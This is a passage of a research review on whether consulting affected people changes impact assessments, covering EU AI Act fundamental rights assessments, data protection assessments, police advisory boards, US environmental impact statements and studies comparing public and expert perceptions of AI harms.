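The sample was mostly male and British, and 99 of the 130 respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people interested in it, so ordinary practice may be worse. But a programmer may not know about a consultation that the legal department ran, which would make the figures too low.

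### The reasons practitioners give

Eight of the ten interviewees said that what outsiders told them could conflict with their employer's commercial interests, and seven said it could contradict what managers or colleagues already believed. In the survey, 23% named the company's attitude as a barrier. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but managers cared only about possible bad press. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Nearly half the interviewees said the hardest part was getting the company to act on what people told them.

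Time and money matter too. Groves and colleagues interviewed practitioners whom they had chosen for their favourable attitude to participation. According to Kallina and colleagues' summary, these practitioners knew what good public participation looked like but had rarely seen it at work, often because of the cost.

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (Russo Botero and Scott, 2025) lists further obstacles to consultation. The report was written for a Spanish consumer federation with IA Ciudadana, a coalition of 17 organisations. The obstacles include disputes over who represents a group, fatigue among people who are asked too often, and people not seeing why an assessment concerns them. Practical details can also exclude people. In a rural poverty project in Argentina, the organisers had to shorten a three-day workshop because women could not attend for that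 long. They then spent four months analysing the results.

Russo Botero and Scott cite research by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency in which private developers said that checking for rights problems was up to "their clients". But Masai, Carta and Arnaldi (2025) point out in *Governing AI Through Assessment* that a client can do little to redesign a finished system. For example, a supplier can leave consultation to the city that buys its fraud model, and the choice of variables may be settled by the time the city consults anyone.

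In 2023, the Spanish presidency argued against compulsory consultation on the grounds that it would burden deployers. Practitioners do mention cost, but their interviews also show that managers may not want to hear what affected communities would say, and simpler forms would not solve that problem. A legal duty might at least get companies to consult, since respondents who thought about compliance gave it a lot of weight, though a reluctant company could still ask late and ignore the replies.

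### Data protection assessments that few outsiders see

Under regulators' guidance, controllers can meet the GDPR's qualified duty to consult with something as simple as a survey, yet Russo Botero and Scott found "little to no evidence" that controllers consult people for their DPIAs. They give no percentage, and a reliable one would be hard to produce because controllers can usually keep their assessments private. Controllers' reasons for consulting nobody would be just as hard to tally.

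By 2023 a group of researchers had collected 130 public data protection impact assessments by hand. Counting how many of them mention consultation would describe only organisations whose assessments had become public. A better count would need a random sample of unpublished assessments, which a regulator, unlike a university, could probably demand.

The Spanish data protection authority sees some unpublished assessments. According to Russo Botero and Scott's summary of its annual reports, the authority complains that controllers treat the assessments as a formality and neglect fundamental rights other than data protection. These complaints are consistent with a lack of consultation but don't measure it.

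Outsiders can check more where the law requires publication. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to publish their risk assessments. A coalition of civil society groups read the first ones from Google, Meta, TikTok and X and found no evidence of meaningful engagement with affected groups. The coalition and its partners, which include about 200 organisations and academics, reported that the platforms had consulted none of them. The platforms may have consulted others, but a company looking widely for European critics would probably have consulted at least one of the 200.

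Canada's federal government has to publish an impact assessment before it uses an automated decision system. Russo Botero and Scott counted 26 on its website. Immigration lawyers learned from one of them which variables a system uses in deciding on work permits, after years of largely failed attempts to get such information. Publication gave the lawyers something to challenge, although it did not give applicants a say beforehand.

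### Trials of fundamental rights assessments

No deployer has yet had to complete a FRIA under the AI Act, so the evidence comes from assessment methods and voluntary trials. Algorithm Audit's *A comparative review of 10 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, which Russo Botero and Scott summarise, compared ten frameworks for doing an assessment, not completed assessments. It scored them against twelve legal, technical, organisational and social criteria. Most frameworks left the public out of the value judgements behind a model. The Council of Europe's method met eleven criteria. The Dutch government's met ten, and a criterion on including stakeholders was among those it missed.

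Masai and colleagues add that frameworks that do collect outsiders' views rarely give them a role in settling conflicts between rights. When they wrote, they knew of only two models that fitted Article 27, one from the Catalan data protection authority and one from researchers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

Utrecht University developed the Dutch method, a 99-page questionnaire, for the interior ministry. Its creators tried it on 15 algorithms that public bodies already had, with a facilitator leading about five hours of discussion on each. Almost all the teams found at least one likely harm and agreed on improvements such as better technical validation, more openness and staff training. One organisation discontinued a fraud-detection algorithm. The instructions suggest inviting a representative of an interest group or citizen panel, but Russo Botero and Scott do not report whether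 any attended. The pilot is good evidence that a structured discussion can uncover harms, and even lead an organisation to discontinue a system, but it can't show what affected people would have added.

The Catalan authority's guide describes four assessments of algorithms for education, health, welfare benefits and hiring. Other trials are confidential. The guide's method relies on a team of experts from several fields. One question for the team is which communities should take part, but the guide gives no specific advice on how to involve them.

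| Evidence, as Russo Botero and Scott describe it | Completed assessments | Did affected people take part? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Audit's review | None, it compares ten methods | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Dutch pilot | 15 | Not stated | Technical checks, openness and training improved; one fraud system ended |
| Catalan guide | 4 published, others confidential | Not stated | Not stated |

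There is no confirmed case of affected people taking part in these 19 assessments, though some may have done so without a mention in the summary.

Both methods are quick. The Catalan guide estimates two or three meetings of three hours each, and argues that a FRIA is therefore not an excessive burden. The Dutch creators think five hours is enough for the questionnaire, but they don't count the time needed for a citizen panel or survey, whose results the team should bring to the meeting. A city that reads only the five-hour figure may conclude that an afternoon is enough for the whole job, although that leaves no time for consultation.

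### Police advisory boards

American police departments have used optional consultation for much longer. Many have a community advisory board, a group of unpaid residents who meet police leaders and comment on policies. These boards go back to the 1960s and multiplied in the 2010s after police violence against Black people. The police chief usually sets up the board and chooses its members, and is free to ignore its advice.

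The Policing Project, a group based at New York University's law school, began a national study of these boards in early 2019. Its staff and lawyers from the firm Latham and Watkins visited cities around the country to learn what makes boards work, according to its *About The Project*. They also interviewed board members. Julian Clark and Barry Friedman, who wrote up the study, state that in many cases they "came to question the utility" of the boards (quoted in Kaminski and Malgieri).

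The Policing Project's *Overview of Community Advisory Boards* (2021) reports that police departments often create a board after a controversial incident, such as a police shooting of an unarmed person, partly to signal that they are accountable. It also reports that members frequently lack the technical knowledge to discuss policy, have no staff or budget, and burn out, and that residents may see a board that the police appointed as serving the police. The group's web page about the study, *Community Advisory Boards*, adds that boards too often result from "pro forma efforts" to look cooperative.

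The study was qualitative, and its summary gives no number of boards visited, so "many" can't be turned into a percentage. But the researchers were looking for good practice, so they are less likely to have picked unusually bad boards. They also concluded that boards can work if they have money, training and a written charter that defines how the police must respond to suggestions. That requirement amounts to a local duty to answer, the second of the four tests.

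Phoenix shows why the duty to publish matters too. Its police department has had its twelve demographic boards for more than a decade and has presented them as important for building trust. But it releases almost nothing about what they discuss or whether their advice changes anything, according to NCJA's *Phoenix Chief's 12 Community Boards Lack Transparency*, which summarises an investigation by journalists at Arizona State University. Residents therefore cannot tell whether the boards have influenced the police.

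### When consultation does change a plan

People with no decision-making power can still change a system, as Amsterdam's Participation Council seems to have done when the city dropped age from its fraud model. Russo Botero and Scott describe an older example from outside AI, a project to supply water to 2.5 million people in Baku, Azerbaijan. Researchers from the city's university and water agency surveyed about 800 households in two rounds, then held interviews and a workshop for 72 people, including water users, officials, academics and journalists.

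The workshop produced broad agreement, and the project added a programme for metering and billing water, along with measures to save water and recover costs. The account comes from the World Bank, which was discussing the policy with the government, and it doesn't show which changes residents had asked for. Metering would also have appealed to the project's funders. A tight schedule limited how far the findings could shape the final recommendations.

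An assessment's findings can depend heavily on who runs it and whom they ask. In north-eastern Brazil, fishing communities accused a sugar company, Usina Trapiche, of driving them from their homes. Coca-Cola and PepsiCo both had interests in the sugar trade, and after a campaign by the charity Oxfam each agreed to assess land rights. Auditors for PepsiCo spent three days at each of three mills, concentrating on legal compliance, and reported no violations. Coca-Cola's study included 929 interviews with farmworkers and 111 with others, and recommended better policies on land ownership and forced labour.

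Oxfam and a local organisation ran their own assessment with the communities, interviewing 60 residents as well as officials and other groups. They concluded that the expulsions had broken Brazilian law and international human rights conventions. The comparison is imperfect because the companies looked at a wider supply chain and Oxfam was campaigning on the residents' side. But an audit that mainly checks legal compliance at the mills is unlikely to find the complaints of people who no longer live nearby.

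Extensive consultation can also achieve little if the organisation is free to ignore it. The Canadian company Goldcorp commissioned a human rights assessment of its Marlin gold mine in Guatemala, and the assessors recorded more than 250 hours of interviews. The communities most opposed to the mine refused to take part. The assessors nevertheless recommended that the company immediately stop buying land and expanding the mine. Mining continued until 2017, and Russo Botero and Scott report little evidence that the company reduced the harm.

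### Which cases become public

Organisations mostly decide which of these cases become public. The Dutch pilot relied on volunteers, so it probably missed the teams most hostile to assessment, and the Catalan authority published only some of its trials. A company has little reason to publish a consultation that revealed a serious problem it then ignored. If the published cases are better than average, organisations usually involve affected people even less than those cases suggest.

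Other pressures make failures more likely to be reported. Journalists investigate systems that have gone wrong, as they did in Rotterdam and Phoenix, and few would cover a council that asked benefit recipients for advice and corrected a form. Russo Botero and Scott also argued for stronger participation, so they had reason to include failures as well as models to follow.

The most successful consultations may be the hardest to find. If residents persuade a city to abandon a system at the planning stage, the city may never write an impact assessment, and nothing appears in a register of algorithms. Amsterdam is unusual because it published the record of a system it decided not to keep.

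## What changed in environmental decisions after public comment

Environmental reviews leave a fuller record than most assessments of AI systems. US federal agencies have usually published a draft of each environmental impact statement (EIS), the comments on it and a final version, so researchers can compare the three. Yet for decades few people checked whether the comments made a difference. Laura López-Hoffman, an environmental researcher at the University of Arizona, called the idea that public feedback leads to better decisions an "untested hypothesis", according to the university's Udall Center. López-Hoffman later helped test it on 108 statements.

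### New risks, known risks and decisions

Suppose a federal agency plans a dam. A fishing club writes in about a spawning ground missing from the draft, so the agency learns of a new risk. Downstream residents argue that the draft underestimates the flood risk, and the agency gives that risk more weight. Comments might also lead the agency to lower the dam, add a fish ladder or drop the project.

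Public comment can reveal new risks without changing a decision, and the reverse also happens. An agency can add a spawning ground to its final environmental impact statement and still build the same dam. It can also move the dam to satisfy angry landowners who told it nothing new. People who value consultation as a way of finding harms should look mainly for new risks, while those who think communities have a right to be heard will care more about whether objections affected the decision. Most of the research measures changed decisions, and very little measures new risks.

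### The 108 impact statements

*Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 environmental impact statement (EIS) processes spanning 22 years. An EIS compares alternative versions of a project, which may differ in size, route or method, and the agency usually prefers one. It also sets out measures to reduce harm (mitigation). The researchers recorded whether the agency changed the alternatives, its preference or the mitigation, and whether it gave public comments as the reason. They concluded that comments led to substantive changes in 62% of the decisions.

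| What the agency changed | Statements with the change | Agency credited public comments | Credited changes as a share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 78 of 108 (72%) | 69 of 78 (88%) | 64% |
| Mitigation plan | 45 of 108 (42%) | 45 of 45 (100%) | 42% |
| Preferred alternative | 21 of 104 (20%) | 21 of 21 (100%) | 20% |

Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of the 108 statements and credited public comments in 69 of those. The row on alternatives gives both 88% and 64% because 69 is 88% of the 78 statements with changed alternatives and 64% of all 108.

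Two of the published percentages are hard to reconcile with these counts. Stava and colleagues report that 11% of cases ended with an entirely new preferred alternative, but 21 out of 104 is 20%. They may have counted only alternatives that were not in the draft for the lower figure, and included switches between existing alternatives in the 21. The overall share of changed decisions, 62%, is also lower than the 64% for alternatives alone, which would be impossible if every changed alternative counted as a changed decision. They may have used a stricter test for decisions, since an agency can revise one alternative and then choose another. On any of these readings, agencies often adjusted a project after comments but seldom switched to a different version of it.

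All the figures rely on the agencies' own explanations. An official who wants to change a project for another reason, such as cost, loses nothing by crediting the public and gains a record that will look good in court. The two perfect scores in the table are a reason for caution, because engineers, budget officers and wildlife agencies also find problems with projects, and at least one of the 45 mitigation plans would probably have changed because of them alone. The scores would be less surprising if the researchers counted letters from other government bodies, which also comment on drafts, as public comments.

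In an opinion piece for the *Arizona Daily Star*, Stava, Emerson and colleagues put the result more strongly, crediting public input with significant changes to almost two in three of the projects. They did the study to assess critics' claims that public comment wastes time and changes little. The counts are good evidence that agencies don't simply ignore comments, but they can't show how many of the projects would have changed anyway.

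The changes agencies make after public comment reveal little about risk. An agency might add an alternative because a commenter found a contaminated well, because it had underestimated traffic noise, or because a senator's constituents were angry. A changed mitigation plan comes closest to a measure of risk, since a new safeguard normally means that the agency took some harm more seriously, but it doesn't show whether the agency already knew about that harm.

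### The text of 27 California statements

Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, measured the documents themselves rather than using the agencies' explanations. They found 47 water and energy projects in California with a final environmental impact statement from 2012 to 2017, and could obtain the draft, the comments and the final version for 27.

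The researchers wanted to measure how much of each document dealt with seven topics: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, climate change, aesthetics, and social and cultural effects. The median draft was 475 pages, too long to code by hand, so they trained a neural network to sort the sentences. They listed typical phrases for each topic, such as "stormwater" for water, and used them to collect 20,000 example sentences per topic from thousands of other impact documents. As examples of irrelevant sentences, they added text from Wikipedia's pages on beer, *Star Trek* and LeBron James.

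The researchers reasoned that if commenters wrote a lot about air quality and the agency took their comments on board, air quality should fill a larger share of the final environmental impact statement than of the draft. Commenters often emphasised different topics from those in the draft, but the final versions closely matched the drafts. The change between draft and final was not significantly different from zero for any of the seven topics.

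This study comes closest to measuring whether agencies gave known risks more weight, but it uses length as the measure of weight. If an agency reversed its conclusion about an endangered species in the same number of words, the method would show no change. The researchers read some of the cases and saw no substantial reversals, so they doubt that such reversals were common. The method would also miss most new risks, because a paragraph on a newly discovered spawning ground hardly changes the proportions of a 500-page document. Only about 26% of the sentences in the comments fell under any of the seven topics, so the analysis excluded most of what the public wrote. The researchers also left out the appendices, where agencies usually reply to comments.

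The public may also have influenced decisions before the draft existed, during scoping or because experienced staff can predict many objections. Ulibarri and colleagues found that agencies often considered ten or more alternatives during scoping but analysed only a few in the draft, and seriously considered only one or two of those. Neumann, in *NEPA and the Dynamics of Public Participation in the Environmental Review Process*, studied scoping comments on a proposed copper and nickel mine in Minnesota. The comments most likely to change later drafts came from interest groups or raised a concern that at least three other participants shared. This is a student's unfinished paper about one mine, so it deserves little weight, but it covers a stage that comparisons of draft and final documents miss.

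The California result and the 108-statement result are compatible, because an agency can switch from one alternative to another, or add a fish ladder, while its analysis of the effects stays almost the same. If that is the usual pattern, comments affect what agencies build more than what they know about the risks.

The two studies also use different units. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Eckerd in which more than half the comments, and up to 80% at some agencies, received only minimal acknowledgement in the final EIS. Most statements could still change even if few comments have any effect, because one influential comment is enough. Suppose each comment independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the project. The chance that none of 1,000 comments changes it is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the project would change in about 63% of cases.

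### Earlier statements and EPA rules

In a doctoral dissertation at Purdue University, *The evaluation of the effects of public involvement on natural resources planning*, Denq examined 78 final statements from the Army Corps of Engineers, the Forest Service and the Federal Highway Administration. Denq concluded that participation affected the agencies' decisions, but that planning officials were reluctant to share power with citizens. Earlier lawsuits against an agency also indirectly affected its behaviour, which suggests that agencies listen partly because of the threat of litigation.

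Federal agencies also take comments on draft regulations, which apply across the country rather than to one site. Desmarais, Hird and Costa (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, studied one major Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on emissions. They compared the wording of the comments with the research cited in the EPA's regulatory impact analysis, the study that justifies a rule, to see whether the cited research changed. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on it. A change in the cited science can lead an agency to weigh a risk differently, but that is not the same as identifying a new risk or changing a decision. Similar wording is also imperfect evidence of influence, because EPA staff and industry scientists read many of the same papers.

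Mass comment campaigns don't seem to change rules much. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* describes an analysis of about 1,000 campaigns aimed at 21 rules the EPA proposed between 2012 and 2016. The EPA responded to most of the comments, but the campaigns did not substantively change the rules. *When Will They Listen?* covers rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when they wanted a different policy. Comments on a rule's legal basis received the most detailed replies but rarely changed the policy. The 42% can't be compared directly with the 62% for impact statements, because the first counts issues and the second counts whole decisions.

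Checking whether a draft mentioned a subject can help separate new risks from reweighted ones. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* does this for hundreds of pressure campaigns about environmental justice, which concerns the unequal burden of pollution on poor and minority communities. If activists raise a subject missing from the draft and the final policy addresses it, they may have put a new problem on the agenda. They may instead have changed how officials weighed a problem if the draft already addressed it and the final version treats it differently. Researchers could do the same with impact statements by checking whether the final version includes harms that the draft did not.

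### Reviews of several hundred cases

Other researchers have pooled case studies by different authors about individual decisions. In *The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions*, Beierle (2000) screened more than 1,800 American case studies and kept 239, which covered decisions such as cleaning up contaminated land, siting industrial facilities and managing parks. Three researchers trained until they agreed at least two-thirds of the time, then scored more than 100 features of each case. In *Democracy in Practice*, Beierle and Cayford used the same 239 cases to argue that participation had improved environmental policy and educated the public.

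Of the 172 cases with enough information to rate the quality of the outcome, 117 (68%) scored high. The criteria included cost-effectiveness, gains for all sides, the opinions of the participants or the case's author, and whether participants had added information that would otherwise have been missing. Participants had added such information in 49 of the 58 cases with evidence on this point. Along the Buffalo River in New York State, for instance, a citizens' committee pushed for better data on water quality, and a researcher credited the committee with improving the environmental database.

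Beierle's 49 out of 58 cases is the closest figure in these studies to a rate for finding new risks. It is probably too high as a general rate, because case-study authors are more likely to mention information from residents than to note its absence. Beierle could not score the other 181 cases on this criterion. The added information could also be something other than a new risk, such as a fact about land use or evidence that a danger is smaller than the agency thought.

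Most of Beierle's cases involved more than consultation. In about half of them, participants sought consensus in a committee or negotiated an agreement. Of the 47 negotiations and mediations, 38 (81%) scored high, compared with 16 of about 30 processes based on public meetings. At the Lipari landfill in New Jersey, the EPA kept tight control of the agenda at public meetings, and residents contributed little. At the Fernald nuclear site in Ohio, a committee with its own consultants spent two years on a cleanup plan. The Department of Energy credited the plan with saving taxpayers more than $2 billion. Negotiations tend to be better funded and have more committed participants, which may account for some of the gap.

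A group at Leuphana University in Germany later built a database of 305 decision processes in wealthy democracies. *Does participatory governance help address long-term environmental problems?* (Rose, Newig and Jager, 2025) analyses 303 of them, about 95% of which were regional or local. Three people independently read each case and scored the environmental standard of the decision from −4 to 4, relative to what would have happened under business as usual. A plan to restore part of the River Brent in London, which ran through a concrete channel, scored 2.6. The average was 0.96 for problems that officials could fix fairly quickly and 0.70 for longer-lasting ones, so the typical decision was a small improvement.

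This database has an advantage over the American before-and-after studies because it includes processes with little or no participation. Across the cases, participants' power over the decision was the most reliable predictor of strong environmental provisions. Rose and colleagues treat consultation as giving participants essentially none of this power. For long-lasting problems, decisions were stronger where participants had reasoned discussions with one another, while the mix of environmental and economic interests made no difference. For shorter-term problems, the mix of interests mattered and discussion did not. These findings are correlations, although the researchers controlled for whether the agency had chosen its process for environmental reasons.

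A strong plan may also never take effect. Beierle cites studies of Great Lakes planning that found no consistent link between good participation and whether anyone carried out the plans.

| Study | New risk identified | Known risk reweighted | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stava and colleagues, 108 impact statements | Not measured | Partly, through mitigation plans | Yes, as agencies explained it |
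| Ulibarri and colleagues, 27 projects | Only if it filled many pages | Yes, by share of text | Not measured |
| Denq, 78 impact statements | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Yes |
| Desmarais and colleagues, one EPA rule | Not measured | Partly, through the science cited | Not measured |
| GW Regulatory Studies Center, 21 EPA rules | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Yes, in the content of the rule |
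| *When Will They Listen?*, major federal rules | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Yes, issue by issue |
| Beierle, 239 cases | Partly, through added information | Not measured separately | Quality of the outcome, not change |
| Rose and colleagues, 303 cases | Not measured | Not measured | Environmental standard of the decision |

### Decisions made without public comment

Almost every full environmental impact statement in the American studies went through a comment period, so there is no comparison group without one. Agencies revise drafts for many reasons, and some projects would have changed anyway. Stava and colleagues found changed alternatives in 72% of their statements. If, for example, agencies would have changed 40% without comments, then comments would account for 32 percentage points, half of the 64% that agencies credited to the public. Nobody knows the true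 rate of change without comments.

An experiment could show whether public comment changes environmental decisions, but the National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* found only a few experiments on participation with control groups and random assignment, and even fewer on environmental decisions. Researchers more often compare processes that happened to be more or less participatory, and those processes may differ in other ways too. Recent changes to American practice may allow a new comparison, because some agencies, such as the Department of the Interior, no longer have to seek public comment on a draft and others still do. But an agency with a choice will probably invite comments on its most disputed projects, which are also the most likely to change.

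### Who "the public" was

In the 62% figure, a short letter from a neighbour and a long technical submission from a pipeline company both count as public comments, but these commenters do not have equal influence. Research that Ulibarri and colleagues review found that businesses submit more comments than individual citizens, and that larger and wealthier organisations are more likely to shape the decision. Eckerd found that agencies were more likely to respond substantively to an organised interest group than to an individual resident.

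The participants in Beierle's cases were often specialists too. In about 40% of the cases with data on expertise, most participants had considerable technical knowledge, and in only 15% most had little or none. Specialists can represent affected people well, as an environmental group's lawyers may, or be affected themselves. But the figures can't show how often agencies changed a plan because of someone who would have to live beside it and had no organisation behind them. Most of Rotterdam's welfare recipients were in a similar position.

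### Why the results don't carry over to soft duties

Nearly all the before-and-after evidence comes from agencies that had to answer comments in public and that opponents could sue over a poor answer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, courts typically cancel an agency's action if the agency broke a procedural duty in a way that casts "serious doubt" on the decision. An official facing a well-argued objection could either change the plan or write a defence good enough to survive a lawsuit, and adding a mitigation measure was sometimes easier.

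The GDPR's qualified duty to consult requires neither a reply nor publication, so an organisation can ignore the same well-argued objection with almost no consequence. The 62% therefore reflects the combined effect of comments, a duty to respond and the threat of legal action. None of the studies compares similar decisions with and without the duty to respond, so how much of the effect would remain without it is unknown.

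The figure might not be too high for organisations that consult voluntarily, because they are probably more willing to listen than the average highway department. Amsterdam's removal of age from its fraud model may be an example of a change made after such consultation. But there may be few such organisations, and the reluctant ones, whose decisions a firm duty would affect most, would consult nobody. Many of the committees and negotiations in Beierle's review were also voluntary. They show what can happen when an agency wants to involve people and gives them a real role, but a qualified duty to seek views doesn't require an agency to do either.

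How well officials prepare for objections also depends on the law. Ulibarri and colleagues suggest that experienced staff deal with likely objections before they publish a draft, because after nearly fifty years of NEPA they know who will object and about what. A city official who has never had to answer a benefit recipient's objections to an algorithm has had no reason to learn who would object or about what.

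## Experiments and surveys on who notices which AI risks

Environmental records show that agencies often change a project after public comment, but they rarely show whether a comment revealed a harm the agency had missed. AI researchers can test more directly whether the public notices harms that experts miss. They can show several groups the same system, or collect what people write about AI unprompted, and compare the results with a list of harms from experts. Each group in these studies misses some harms. Ordinary users and members of stereotyped groups notice harms that experts describe only in general terms, but they tend to overlook harms that happen out of sight, such as those caused by the way a company gathered its training data.

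The results depend on how researchers decide whether two descriptions refer to the same risk. For example, experts may list a risk simply as "privacy", while a user may fear that a chatbot will leak conversations about intrusive thoughts. One researcher would count the user's fear as a new risk, and another would file it under privacy.

### Harms that people describe on Reddit

The largest comparison, *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), draws on 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model picked out 575,000 posts about AI harms and sorted them into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without using any existing list. Two researchers then compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines published expert frameworks into 24 types of risk.

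The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the 24 types, partly covered eight and missed three. It also contained harms that the MIT list lacked:

- pay algorithms that delivery drivers and other gig workers consider unfair
- companies training models on users' data without proper consent
- extra work caused by employers who adopt AI tools too early
- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion

Some of these are more specific descriptions of harms that experts already list. Training without consent, for example, is a kind of privacy violation. The detail still helps developers, who can do little with the word "privacy" but can fix an opt-out setting that resets after every update, which some posters complained about. Grief over a discontinued companion looks more like an addition to the experts' lists.

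The experts' list covered the concentration of power better than the Reddit list did. A few Reddit users wrote about this risk, but it had no category in the Reddit list, so a developer that relied on Reddit alone would have missed it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 AI risk experts, 23.5% put it among their top three concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

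Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. In a check of 100 posts, about three in ten of those the language model had labelled as AI harms were something else. People can also post only about systems they know exist. Gig workers know that an algorithm sets their pay, but welfare recipients like those in Rotterdam may not know that one is scoring them.

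### Developers' warnings and reported incidents

Developers see the risks differently because they test the models themselves. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. About 64,000 had a section on risks, but some 85% of those sections had no substance, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. The researchers compared the remaining warnings with the MIT repository and 869 incidents that volunteers had compiled from news reports.

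| Type of risk | Share of developers' warnings | Share of researchers' risks | Share of reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud with deepfakes | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers concentrated on bias (44% of their warnings) and technical failures (37%). Both are also common in the incident reports, so these concerns were reasonable, but the developers said little about what other people might do with their models.

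These figures are shares of each list, so a low figure doesn't prove that a group missed a risk. The developers' shares also include thousands of warnings copied from one model to another. The incident list came entirely from news reports, which are a poor record of slow harms. Rao and colleagues note that all three sources lack the views of users and affected communities.

### People judging harm to their own group

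Other researchers show people from different groups the same AI output and ask whether it is harmful. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people in 30 groups defined by age, gender and ethnicity. The participants rated 1,000 images, each shown with its prompt. Volunteers had written the prompts to get unsafe pictures out of image generators.

To find what each group noticed, the researchers drew five of the group's ratings of an image and five of everyone else's, 100 times. They counted the image if, in at least half of the draws, the group's average marked it as unsafe and the others' average did not. South Asian, Latino and Black raters each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that everyone else passed, about 5% or 6% of the 450 images chosen to test for bias. Trained safety raters and two automated filters also passed many biased images that the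 diverse panel found harmful.

The researchers chose images on which earlier raters had disagreed, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary output. They also don't know the backgrounds of the trained raters, who may have missed the bias because of their guidelines. The panel found new examples of bias, which was already a widely recognized risk.

An earlier Google DeepMind study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), looked separately at who notices a harm and who can provoke one. In it, 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its safety rules, a practice called red teaming. When the conversations concerned hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, members of that group judged that the chatbot had broken the rules in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 39%. The difference was clear for hate speech (50% against 41%) but not for stereotypes (44% against 41%). Members were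 no better than outsiders at getting the chatbot to break the rules.

The chatbot dates from January 2024 and models have improved greatly since, so its failure rates are out of date. The gap between members and outsiders may have persisted, because it depends on the people judging. The gap suggests that affected people are better at recognising how serious an output is than at finding the prompt that produces it. In the terms used for environmental decisions, this is closer to giving a known risk more weight than to identifying a new one.

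In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean regional universities to search chatbots for harms against their own group. Employers and others often treat people from these universities as inferior to graduates of leading universities in Seoul. The participants drew on discrimination they had experienced to decide what to try on the chatbots. The study is useful evidence about how lived experience guides a search, but it can't show what outsiders would have missed, because nobody from a Seoul university did the same task.

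Participants found the work stressful and reported negative thoughts about their own group, but they also said they felt empowered by protecting others from the same treatment. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants with symptoms of trauma, so a company that asks affected people to test its model without such screening could do more harm.

A higher rate of flags doesn't always mean more harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings could change by 100 points when researchers reworded a dangerous request without changing its meaning. This kind of noise is a reason to ask people to explain their ratings, as both Google teams did, though it would not make one ethnic group consistently stricter than another.

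### Harms the public tends to miss

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested 960 Americans with stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each of the 24 stories illustrated one of 12 ways generative AI goes wrong, and eight experts had agreed on which one it showed. In one story, a student researching a current event receives long excerpts from a paywalled news article because of how the developer collected its data.

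Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in the output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures in the developer's earlier decisions, including data collection. This helps explain why consultation can't replace technical testing, which Amsterdam's analysts used to find the nationality bias in their fraud model.

In this part of the study, the researchers judged participants' answers against the experts', so participants could match the experts but not do better. When the researchers asked open-ended questions about risks, participants named a wide range across the different stories.

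Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the German public about 71 possible effects of AI. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average risk rating was 34.7 for the public and 19.3 for the experts. Perceived benefits influenced the experts' overall judgement about three times as much as perceived risks did, but only about twice as much among the public.

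Everybody received the same list of risks, so the public's higher ratings are better evidence that the two groups weigh the same risks differently than that the public saw more risks. The experts were more worried about one important item, since they thought it more likely that AI would favour certain groups of people. The expert sample was small, mostly male and recruited largely through the researchers' own contacts.

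### How the question is asked

The number of risks people can name depends on the help they receive. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a control group received no story, a second group read one, and a third also discussed it interactively. The researchers sorted the answers into 17 types of harm.

In the control group, three types of harm made up 79% of the answers: worse health, loss of a service, and privacy violations. Some types, including cultural harms and harms to political life, appeared only in the discussion group. The researchers measured the spread of answers with entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly across more types. Entropy was 2.33 for the control group, 2.93 for the readers and 3.70 for the discussion group. These values imply base-2 units, in which they are equivalent to answers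 spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 types.

A wider spread doesn't necessarily mean more accurate foresight, since a story can lead people to imagine harms that will never occur. A group that gives more answers will also tend to cover more types. Even so, the consultation method seems to strongly affect the answers, and the GDPR lets the controller choose it. A city that sends benefit recipients a one-question survey will probably get a short list like the control group's, and could then conclude that consultation adds little.

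Developers can also ask a language model to draft the list. *Farsight* (2024) presented a tool that suggested uses, affected people and harms while developers were building an application. The suggestions often prompted developers to think of more. After the tool named teachers as affected by a maths tutoring app, one participant added that teachers might struggle to fit the app into their lessons. But some participants rejected the idea that the app could harm students who didn't use it, so putting non-users on the list doesn't guarantee that developers will consider them.

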